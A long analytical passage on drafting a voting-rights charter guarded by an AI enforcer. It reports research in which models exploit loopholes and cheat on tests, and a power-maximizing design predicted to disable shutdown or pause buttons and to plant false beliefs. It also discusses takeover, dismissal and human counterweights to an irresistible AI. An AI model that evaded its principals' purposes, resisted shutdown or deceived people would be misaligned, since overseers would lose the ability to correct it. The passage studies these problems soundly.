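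The squares produce this result because they favor a certain outcome over an uncertain one. Without them, the election would come out ahead, but only by about a thousandth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham offer a better solution in a footnote to the 2026 paper, where they suggest also measuring what groups can achieve together. The voters as a group can get either plan for certain, so they have 1 bit with a working election and 0 without it. But a million adults can form far more groups than any computer could check, so someone would have to choose which ones count, and the possible groups include the 600,000 people who want to take the vote from the northerners.

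It also matters whose power the system preserves. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trained an AI assistant to increase a related measure of one simulated user's power, and found that this could reduce the power of a bystander in the same environment. An enforcer that tried to keep ministers powerful could similarly reduce the power of voters.

Heitzig and Potham analyzed how their system would behave in simple situations. It would make binding promises, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. It would also ask for confirmation before acting. If a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, her chance of getting what she wants, after a small penalty for delay, is 0.89 without confirmation and 0.96 with one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it slightly. An energy authority with such a system would at least ask the valley's residents to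 confirm their decision before acting on it.

Heitzig and Potham also predict that the system would usually disable a button that could destroy it, since people would permanently lose its help, and that it might disable a pause button if it considered its help important enough. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this led them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behavior is undesirable, because it would occur only when it increased people's total power by their measure. They call for independent experts to look for flaws in the whole approach. Until then, their measure is more useful for finding out who has lost power than as the aim of an enforcer that nobody can stop.

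### Testing the drafts

The table tests each method on four failures: the assembly approves an energy plan because it can't assess it, the assembly votes only on parks and schools, a judge never opens the file, and the residents' evening assistant persuades them to give up their valley. The results for the last two apply only if the drafters have rewritten Articles 2 and 3 in the same style.

| Draft | Relocated decision | Minor ballots | Ineffective appeal | Shaped consent |
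|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Fails, since the assembly still votes on the plan | Works for the subjects listed | Catches high fees and long delays but not the unread file | Catches missing facts but not the assistant |
| Broad standard | Works if an "effective share" includes being able to reject the plan | Works if "governing" means more than parks | Works if the enforcer expects judges to find errors | Works if the enforcer looks at what happened before the request |
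| Purpose clause | Works once someone shows that the assembly can't choose otherwise | Works, with disputes about what matters most | Works, since an unread file protects nobody | Rules out manipulation but sets no limit on honest persuasion |
| Ban on circumvention | Works if following advice can count as moving a decision | Fails for subjects the assembly never controlled | Fails, since a careless judge isn't evading anything | Works if the authority meant to influence the answer |
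| Required level | Works if testers simulate a rejected plan | Works if they estimate the stakes fairly | Works if courts must find a set share of known errors | Needs a limit on sway, which is hard to measure |
| Power over outcomes | Works only if it counts the voters' joint power | Works only if it counts the voters' joint power | Works, since losing a payment leaves the woman fewer options | Fails, since the residents could still stay if they wanted to |

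Shaped consent is the hardest failure to draft against. Under the sixth draft, the enforcer measures what people could get. This avoids the problem with Bob, but it also means the enforcer finds no loss when somebody changes what people want.

The purpose clause never fails completely in the table, and it requires no measurements. But it works only if whoever applies it understands the purpose and is willing to serve it, perhaps centuries after the drafters have died.

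### Preserving minds that knew the founders

The founders of the charter could leave behind an interpreter as well as a text. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers what an institution could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper points out that writing preserves too little of what its authors thought. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a technology invented long after their deaths. An AGI system, however, could talk at length with the founders of an institution about its purpose and how they would decide all kinds of difficult cases. The institution could then store the system without errors, in many places, and consult it later.

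Suppose the charter's founders told such a system that they wanted people to control whatever everyone depends on, whoever owns it. If a dispute about computing power arose 200 years later, the enforcer could start a copy of the system, explain what computing power had become, and ask whether the assembly should allocate it. The copy could answer from its conversations with the founders, which no written clause could fully record.

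An enforcer that works and learns for two centuries may gradually change its values. A copy kept in storage would not have changed this way, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy for important or unfamiliar questions. The copy must first learn about the new situation, and whoever explains it could bias the answer. They therefore propose explaining it to several copies in different ways and having the copies discuss the question. To reduce random errors, they suggest a majority vote. If each of five copies has an independent 10 percent chance of getting a case wrong, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

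A vote among the copies can't correct a mistake they all share. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about this kind of problem when they discuss concepts. An AI system's goals depend on its other concepts, and if those shift in meaning, it is unclear what will happen to the goals. The charter gives every adult a vote. If people could one day copy their minds into computers, would a woman's ten copies have ten votes? The preserved system retains the founders' exact meaning of "adult", but nobody could be copied in their time, so they may never have meant anything that settles the question. All five copies of the system might give the same confident answer without any basis in what the founders thought.

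An institution could avoid such questions by preventing the changes that raise them. Finnveden and colleagues mention halting progress in philosophy, or even technology, as extreme versions of this. That would keep the meaning of "adult" clear, but it would greatly harm the people the charter is supposed to serve.

A preserved interpreter could instead say when the founders had no answer. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for the documents that developers use to train AI models. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision would be contested if people still disagreed about it after informed debate, and the text would then include the minority's version with the same standing as the majority's. An underdetermined provision would be left to later interpreters. The charter's founders could mark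 the vote itself as settled and the votes of copied minds as underdetermined, which would stop an enforcer from presenting its own view as the founders' view.

### Law-following AI and two company documents

Some legal scholars want the law to bind AI agents directly. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They worry about an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its principal and will commit crimes for him.

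Law-following AI would give some protection against open violations. If a minister told the register's AI system to strike out 100,000 names, the system would refuse. But law-following AI would not stop anyone from hollowing out Article 1 in its original form, because nobody has to break the article to do that. If AI agents will obey the law very strictly, it becomes more important that the law protects the substance of people's rights.

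AI companies already write documents that tell their models how to behave. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains aims and reasons and leaves their application to the model's judgment, with fixed rules for a short list of things Claude must never do. Where the text is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account its explanations and the intentions behind it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec explains less and leaves less to judgment, relying more on a ranking of instructions by who gave them. Like the constitution, it asks the model to follow the spirit of a text, considering the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording.

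The documents differ more on illegitimate power. Anthropic compares Claude to the many people whose help has traditionally been needed to seize power, and wants it to refuse that help, as they could. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone gained it, whether elections, courts and other checks still constrain it, and whether its holder acts openly. Under the Model Spec, people should not use OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The model also must not enforce laws or morality on its own initiative.

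Anthropic's questions are more useful for recognizing a hollow right, since an election that changes nothing doesn't constrain anyone. Participation in the literal sense can be high even where votes have no effect. But neither company wrote its document for an enforcer. A model does some good by refusing to help a minister bypass the assembly, whereas an enforcer would also have to stop the minister from using another model. OpenAI's ban on self-appointed enforcement is a sensible precaution for a product that millions of people use, and it would have to give way if a polity appointed an AI system as an enforcer.

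### How AI models read legal texts

Experiments give some idea of how an AI enforcer might interpret the charter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, and none worked.

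In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner reported the same pattern in a later experiment. AI models and judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models followed the governing rules correctly every time, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner suggested that this strength might also be a weakness. Law students apply the law rigidly too, and he asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

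A formalist enforcer follows the law, and a purpose clause is part of the law, so it may give effect to the purpose of Article 1. The clause may make more difference to an AI judge than to a human one, who might consider the purpose even without it. The experiments don't test this, because neither compared a text with a purpose clause to one without.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an AI agent working for a simulated asset management firm in Hong Kong, under pressure to bend the rules. The agent broke them in 13 of 15 runs. The breaches stopped after the researchers added a statement of purpose, a restriction on one tool, a check before one action and a log. The study covers one task at one kind of firm, and its authors say it shows that the problem and the remedy exist, but not how common either is. For the charter, it suggests combining a stated purpose with a few simple controls.

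Researchers disagree about how well models grasp purposes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their answers averaged 72 percent for factual correctness and less than 40 percent for legal reasoning. The examiners found that GPT-4.1's rulings could look professional to someone without legal training, but even the most fluent models missed the purposes and context that guide a judge. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) studied how models decide whether someone has violated a rule, and concluded that they have some genuine conceptual competence. The two studies set different tasks, and models have improved greatly since, so neither is a good guide to what an enforcer could understand.

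Being good at interpreting a right also wouldn't by itself entitle an AI enforcer to do it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a legitimate legal interpretation requires more than suitable words, and that supporters of AI interpretation haven't explained what else it requires. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the apparent neutrality of AI legal analysis to an old hope of removing human subjectivity from judging. If an enforcer ruled in polished prose that "public decision" excludes computing power, people might not notice that it had made a choice.

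A system can also understand a purpose and still evade it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told AI models to keep as many gold rings as they could while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" rings. In 318 of 480 trials, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one ring. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always correctly answered more than one.

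In another of their tests, the models applied a tax law with an ambiguous condition, such as "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". An unmarried New Yorker who has donated meets this condition if the donation is enough on its own, but not if the law requires everyone to live in Texas. The researchers then swapped the tax rates, so a model that always read the condition the same way would produce the lower tax in one case and the higher tax in the other. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B were among the models that tended to switch to whichever reading produced the lower tax.

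Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash exploited the request for rings, but several reasoning models based on DeepSeek R1 exploited neither ambiguity. Choi and colleagues gave the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, so their experiment didn't show that models look for loopholes unprompted. But an enforcer might well have a conflicting goal, such as keeping its own computers running. Newer models have also proved better at exploiting flaws, as METR found when one cheated on METR's software tests.

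*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a test in which a model searches an old version of a real regulation for loopholes, and the researchers check whether it found the one that regulators later closed. The charter's drafters could use a similar method before adopting a text, by having several AI systems look for ways to obey every word of it and still leave the voters without control.

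### Discretion and evasion

Critics can object to almost any draft. The enforcer decides what broad terms mean and so gains much of the power that Article 1 was supposed to give voters, but officials and companies will find ways around narrow terms.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) gives some support to the second half of this objection. It simulates firms that learn how a regulator applies its rules. The easier it was to compute whether a firm complied, the more firms ended up just inside the legal line. A regulator that adjusted its rules in the ordinary way reduced harm to consumers from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale, but hardly affected this clustering. Measures aimed directly at gaming reduced both the harm and the clustering without costing more, though some firms still operated just inside the line. The paper acknowledges that these results depend on assumptions about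 how firms behave.

An AI enforcer with a duty to protect everyone's "effective share" could block a nuclear power plan that 60 percent of voters had chosen, on the ground that it would limit future voters' choices. Even if the enforcer sincerely believed this, it would have replaced the voters' energy policy with its own.

Drafters can, however, define broadly when the enforcer may intervene and narrowly what it may then do. Suppose the purpose clause lets it act whenever voters have lost control of a major decision, but only by returning that decision to the assembly or the voters. Intervening by mistake then usually does much less harm than failing to intervene. After a mistaken intervention, the assembly has to vote again and can make the same choice. If a narrow rule prevents the enforcer from intervening, voters may lose control of energy for decades.

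An enforcer that kept returning energy plans it opposed could wear the assembly down, which would be a form of agenda control. The article should therefore let it return the same decision only once per term. A second vote also comes too late to undo anything irreversible, so the enforcer needs the power to delay irreversible decisions briefly. Officials could exploit that power by calling ordinary decisions irreversible.

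Examples can make a broad clause more predictable without turning it into a list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how lawyers argue from cases whose outcome is already fixed, so nobody has to write down every rule in advance. It adds that analogy is incomplete, because cases don't show by themselves which similarities matter. A purpose clause can help identify those similarities. The charter could attach two examples to Article 1. In the first, an assembly has approved 400 energy plans but employs nobody who could write a different one, so it has lost control of energy. In the second, an assembly always follows its flood engineers' advice but has dismissed an engineer before and could do so again, so it has kept control of flood defenses.

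### A combined draft

A new Article 1 could combine these methods as follows.

1. Every adult may vote for an assembly every four years. No majority may take this vote away from anyone.
2. The vote exists so that the adults of the polity together control the public decisions that most affect their lives. Anyone who applies this article must read it in that light and follow the attached examples.
3. These decisions include taxes, energy, policing, defense and the allocation of computing power. Any 50,000 adults may put a further subject to a binding vote in their own words.
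4. The assembly may openly delegate a decision for up to four years. If anyone else makes it in practice, by whatever route, the enforcer must return it to the assembly once per term, with the staff and information the assembly needs to choose differently.
5. Every two years, independent testers must publish the voters' reach and the methods they used. If it is below 60 percent, the enforcer must investigate.
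6. The enforcer may delay an irreversible decision for up to 90 days so that the assembly or the voters can consider it. It may not choose between policies or try to influence how people vote.

If the assembly approves every energy plan because it can't judge them, clause 4 gives it engineers and alternative plans as well as another vote. Computing power is on the list, and people can add whatever the drafters failed to foresee. Missing the required level of reach only starts an investigation, so a ministry gains little by gaming it. The draft keeps the underlying idea of maximizing people's power in the word "together", but leaves out the instruction itself because an enforcer that followed Heitzig and Potham's individual measure might abolish the election.

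Several cases would still defeat the revised right. Clause 6 bars the enforcer from influencing voters, but not a company whose assistant talks to most of them every evening. A ban on political conversation with AI would do more harm than good, and nobody knows how to write a limit on influence that also allows honest argument. Articles 2 and 3 would need similar revisions, and consent would have the same gap.

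Returning a power doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Training people who understand the grid takes years, and members might delegate energy to the same AI system again every four years with hardly any debate. Clause 4 would allow that, and voters might even want it. Some decisions also have to be made too quickly to be returned to voters. If a defense system has ten seconds to respond to a missile, voters can at most control its standing orders. The article would also do nothing for a religious minority that loses every vote, beyond protecting its right to vote.

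Like the model that kept its gold rings, the enforcer might also know exactly what the founders meant by the article but fail to apply it because it prefers another reading. Better wording would make the evasion easier to recognize, but people would need some power over the enforcer to correct it.

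## The power of the enforcer itself

An enforcer that can guarantee people's rights against everyone can also ignore those rights, because nobody is strong enough to stop it. If someone were strong enough to stop it, they could also violate the rights it protects, so it couldn't guarantee those rights against everyone.

A numerical example makes this dilemma more precise, although nobody could really measure power this way. Suppose five bodies, such as the army, the police and the largest companies, have 20 units of power each, and the enforcer has 50. It can defeat any two of them but not three. Three of the bodies can therefore force it to change course if it begins to misread Article 1, but they can also strike the northerners off the electoral register and defeat the enforcer when it intervenes. With 110 units it could resist all five, but then nobody could correct it.

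Designers can't avoid this choice, but they can influence which groups can overrule the enforcer. A human police force is stronger than any gang but weaker than the whole population, so only a very broad group could defeat it. Where people have no counterweight, they add no strength to such a group. The group able to overrule the enforcer would then consist of AI systems and the few people who command them, unless the designers arranged otherwise.

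### Sparrow on friendly masters

Some philosophers think an enforcer that nobody could resist would wrong people even if it always behaved well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that computers might, if we are lucky, keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

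1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them, meaning that nothing has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. Even a friendly superintelligent AI would have that capacity.
4. So people should not want such an AI to exist.

The second premise comes from Pettit, who holds that interference is arbitrary if the people affected can't control it. Sparrow adds that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify what it does in terms citizens accept, and lose power if it fails to convince them. The charter's enforcer could meet the first requirement by explaining every ruling and asking people what they want. It would fail the second because citizens couldn't overthrow it, and Sparrow considers their ability to overthrow their rulers the ultimate check.

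Sparrow bases the third premise on the common assumption that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. He admits he struggles to judge whether anyone will build one. But the argument applies to any enforcer that no one can resist, superintelligent or not, and a guarantee that holds against everyone requires such an enforcer.

An enforcer could control people without ever intervening. New Haven's citizens' commission may have influenced the mayor in this way. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a slave who adjusts his behavior to what his master would want, even though the master is kind and never interferes.

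### If the enforcer's own values bind it

Unlike a tolerant king, an AI system might have values that permanently rule out violating the charter, so one could argue that it dominates nobody.

Sparrow answers that the system could still harm people if it wanted to, which is enough for domination. He accepts that people might remain free if the system were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests. But he doubts that such a system would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Fixed motives could also go wrong if the system's idea of people's interests differed from their own.

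Luck has a good reply to the doubt about agency, which is that most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. The other two doubts are harder to answer. An enforcer that nobody can punish would need what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "internal point of view", treating a rule as a standard for one's own conduct even without the threat of a penalty. Kolt would welcome AI systems with this attitude, but thinks it is an open question whether researchers can build them. Goodhart effects would also make the attitude hard to measure. Even if such an enforcer is possible, people might have no way to tell whether theirs was really bound by its values.

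Even if the enforcer were reliably bound, whoever chose its values would still hold power, and whoever could retrain it would hold even more. Pettit raised the first point as an objection to a robot that runs a state.

Luck's main reply is that domination by an AI isn't always bad. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilization that might one day threaten it. In one version, a friendly AI can't act against humanity's interests, and the plan succeeds. In the other, the AI stops it. Luck prefers the second, and concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He compares this to parents, who should have some power over their children that the children can't control.

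Most people would probably agree about the aliens, but the example stipulates that the AI is right, and Luck isn't confident that a real AI would be the right kind of agent. The same permission would let the charter's enforcer block a nuclear power plan that it sincerely considered an atrocity. A narrow exception for mass killing would be easier to defend than a general power to act for the right reasons, though the enforcer would still decide when the exception applied.

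### Hall on enlightened absolutists

The enforcer's values also depend on its developers. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) compares the AI company Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia. Frederick believed in religious tolerance and a free press and opposed torture, but no institution bound his successors to these values. Hall, a political economist, considers Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly thoughtful. But the company writes, interprets and enforces the constitution and can rewrite it, and nobody outside can stop a change. Claude has a duty to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, including any by Anthropic, but the company could retrain the model. Hall asks what would happen to the company's values after a stock market listing, a hostile takeover or a change of leadership.

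*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points to an existing limit of Anthropic's constitution, which covers only the company's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic told *TIME* that models it supplies to the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution. The paper also credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but the constitution played no part in this.

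Hall's comparison fits anyone who could retrain the charter's enforcer. Each update would be like a succession, after which the new version might not share the old one's restraint. The comparison fits the enforcer itself less well, because it needn't die and its founders could preserve an unchanged copy. Testers could also give copies of it different aims and watch what they did, which nobody could do with Frederick. But the enforcer is more dangerous than Frederick in one way, because it wouldn't depend on its subjects for taxes and soldiers as he did.

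Hall's better model is England after 1688, where the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. Parliament's promise of money and the threat of removal gave the Crown a reason to keep the bargain. As a first step for Anthropic, he suggests an outside board of five to seven members that might delay any release by 90 days. The charter could have a similar board approve every change to the enforcer's training. To be effective, the board would need to control something the developer needs, such as one of the keys for installing an update. This would restrain the developer, but not an enforcer that changed its own training.

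### Voting to give up the vote

Suppose 60 percent of the charter's voters choose to repeal Article 1 and let the enforcer govern. If the enforcer refuses, their votes have no effect on a question as serious as who governs them. If it obeys, a manipulated majority can end self-government for everyone, including the 40 percent who voted against repeal and the children who couldn't vote.

Constitutions usually deal with this through *entrenchment*, which makes them harder to amend than ordinary laws. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) includes entrenchment in its definition of a constitution for AI agents that help run buildings. Different forms of entrenchment protect against different things.

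A *delay* of a year between the vote and the repeal gives people time to reconsider. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI systems' effect on opinions had disappeared after five to ten months. But a delay achieves little without a second vote, because people who change their minds would have no way to act on their new opinion.

*Repeated votes* give them one. Suppose most people don't want repeal, but a skilled campaign has a 30 percent chance of winning any single vote. If the results are independent, its chance of winning three in a row is 2.7 percent. If the same AI assistant talks to everyone throughout, the results won't be independent, and the chance could be close to 30 percent. A campaign needs to succeed only once, and even with independent results, one that tried every four years for a century would have about an even chance of doing so.

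*Supermajorities* increase the number of people a campaign must persuade. If 40 percent sincerely favor repeal, a simple majority requires converting about 17 percent of the others, and a two-thirds majority requires converting 44 percent. In the same experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system. This suggests that a system that talks to everyone may be able to reach two-thirds, although the figure doesn't predict how people would vote on their own constitution. Supermajorities also have a serious drawback, which is that just over a third of voters could stop the rest from repairing a badly written article.

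The last option is to *protect only the ability to reverse course*. The enforcer would let voters change or suspend anything except the means of changing it back. For example, they could let an AI system make all laws for eight years, but its authority would then lapse unless they renewed it, and 50,000 adults could force an earlier vote.

That is still a refusal, and it leaves voters with no influence over one question. But the reversibility rule is the best of the four. A majority that is right about AI government loses very little, since it can renew the arrangement every eight years. If the majority was wrong or manipulated, voters can reverse the decision, so one lucky campaign in a century no longer settles the matter permanently. Adding a second vote a year after the first would take little extra effort.

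The rule has weaknesses of its own. An AI system that governed for eight years could start a war or use up a resource, and no later vote would undo that. It could also persuade people to renew its authority each time. And an assembly that hadn't met for eight years might have no members who knew how to govern.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months to preserve the constitution but not alter it. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the office's success to conditions outside the legal text. The dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. An irresistible enforcer would meet none of these conditions,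 so a time limit on its authority would hold only if the enforcer chose to respect it.

### Perfect enforcement and legal reform

People who want to change the charter also need room to campaign. Human authorities detect only some offenses, but Kolt warns that AI systems might one day achieve "perfect enforcement", discovering and punishing even the smallest. This would end civil disobedience, and it could obstruct legal reform because people might be punished before they could make their case. Rosa Parks broke a segregation law in 1955 when she refused to give up her seat on a bus in Alabama. An enforcer that prevented every offense would have prevented hers, and with it the arrest that set off the Montgomery bus boycott.

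The charter's enforcer protects rights and needn't enforce every law, which removes part of the danger. But it might treat a campaign to amend Article 1 as an attempt to take away people's votes. Perfect enforcement would also make the enforcer's mistakes harder to correct. Today, officials who believe a court has misread the constitution can delay complying while others argue for a different reading. An enforcer that secured instant compliance would leave no time for that debate.

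The charter should therefore state that nobody breaches it by arguing for its amendment or repeal. Penalties against ordinary people should wait until a court has heard their challenge to the rule. The enforcer shouldn't give ministries the same delay, because they could go on violating rights for as long as their lawyers prolonged the case.

### When the loss of influence is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines humanity as permanently disempowered if it permanently loses both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. This could happen while people are numerous and prosperous and still have formal authority. Delegating decisions to AI, even on a large scale, doesn't meet the definition if people can still revise the arrangement.

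The definition separates two things that an ordinary election result doesn't reveal.

| | People have a realistic way to restore influence | They have none |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes have influence now** | A working democracy | An obedient enforcer that nobody can resist |
| **Votes have no influence now** | Eight years of AI government with a working way back | Permanent disempowerment |

An Article 1 with no practical effect is therefore not yet permanent disempowerment. Neither is rule by an obedient enforcer, although Sparrow would call it slavery. Excluding such rule from the definition seems too reassuring, because a single change in the enforcer's aims could leave people with nothing. The definition is more useful if one treats losing the ability to reverse the arrangement as a serious harm in itself, even while votes still count.

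Permanence is also hard to establish. Writing about civilizational collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. A polity that waits for proof will wait too long, so it has to test its means of recovery while it still has influence.

### Several enforcers

One remedy is to have other enforcers restrain the one that goes wrong. Rost analyzed a single superintelligent authority and left open how far several with different aims could check one another. *Against Coercion* (2026), by contrast, claims that if many AI systems have a legally secure existence, none will try to dominate the rest.

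The mechanism could be the one that Weingast described for citizens. Suppose five equally strong enforcers would all act against any one of them that disregarded a vote. An enforcer that wanted to keep plan A after a vote for plan C would face the other four, so it would obey. The voters would have force behind them even though they could no longer strike. But if all five expected one another to ignore the vote, ignoring it would be just as stable. A balance of power among enforcers therefore doesn't determine whether they use their power for people or divide the polity among themselves.

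Having several enforcers is a real safeguard if they don't share the same weaknesses, which probably requires different developers and different underlying models. Each must also be able to act against another without its cooperation. To test this in a system with five enforcers, testers could show copies of four of them evidence that the fifth has blocked a vote, then see whether they intervene even when they would gain from joining it. The evidence enforcers act on must also be sound. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* uses a separate system to check whether agents follow the rules, and acknowledges that a constitution inherits the errors of whatever verifies it.

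### Replacing the enforcer

People could also keep the right to dismiss the enforcer and install another. Rost requires that identifiable human institutions hold this right and be able to use it with the abilities they have. A vote to dismiss the enforcer would have little force if the enforcer only had to consider it. Objections under one EU procedure are similarly weak. If national parliaments with a third of the allocated votes object to a proposed EU law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments.

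To be able to dismiss the enforcer in practice, the polity would need a trained successor from another developer and people who could cut off the old system's access to police and computers. It could also replace the enforcer every four years, whether or not anyone had complained. Regular handovers would show that the procedure works when the enforcer accepts replacement. They would be weaker evidence that it works on an enforcer that would resist, since such a system might comply until it could resist successfully.

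People also have to know when dismissal is necessary. Rost notes that a central bank can be opaque and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders, so one check can fail without the others failing. If three checks each miss 20 percent of abuses and fail independently, only 0.8 percent of abuses escape all three. When an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, all three checks depend on the overseers' same limited ability to judge what it is doing. In the worst case, all three checks miss the same abuses, and 20 percent escape.

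*Against Coercion* opposes this approach, claiming that people's ability to turn a superintelligent AI off would be its main reason to take over. It proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of the computers they need and of their own *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The worry is reasonable, because a system that expects to be destroyed has more reason to resist. But inalienable ownership would permanently remove some of the polity's computing power from voters' control. The polity could give up less control and still reduce the danger by promising to store a dismissed enforcer intact. Either promise would matter less to a system strong enough to secure its own survival.

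### What people could still withhold

The remaining option is to deliberately preserve some human power over the enforcer. *Digital Domination* uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the reciprocal power that free people have over those who govern them. People might keep ownership of the power stations that supply the enforcer's computers, or keep the skills to run the grid by hand.

Suppose the enforcer's computers shut down unless at least 300 members of a randomly chosen panel of 500 adults approve their operation each month. Any 201 members could then stop the enforcer by withholding approval. A faction supported by 20 percent of adults could expect about 100 seats and would almost never get 201. If 60 percent of adults wanted to stop the enforcer, they could expect about 300 seats, more than enough. The panel would let a broad group overrule the enforcer but not a narrow one, as long as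 nobody bribed or threatened its members. A majority hostile to the northerners could also shut down the enforcer that protects them, so its duties should then pass automatically to another enforcer.

This counterweight is only as strong as the loss it could impose on the enforcer. If the enforcer could build its own power stations in two years, people would have at most two years to notice and stop it. People would also have to be able to live without the enforcer. A panel would probably never shut it down if that would black out every hospital. Engineers might prevent this by running the grid by hand, but they would need regular practice on the real grid, which would cost money and perhaps cause some failures. Panel members who asked the enforcer's own assistant how to vote would provide no independent check on it.

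Having several ways to recover is safer than having one, but the benefit is limited. If rival enforcers, dismissal and the panel each had an independent 50 percent chance of working, at least one would work 87.5 percent of the time. But all three depend on people noticing that something is wrong. If the chance of that is 40 percent, the overall chance of recovery is only 35 percent. Adding a fourth method as good as the others would raise it to 37.5 percent, whereas better independent testing that raised the chance of noticing to 50 percent would raise it to about 44 percent.
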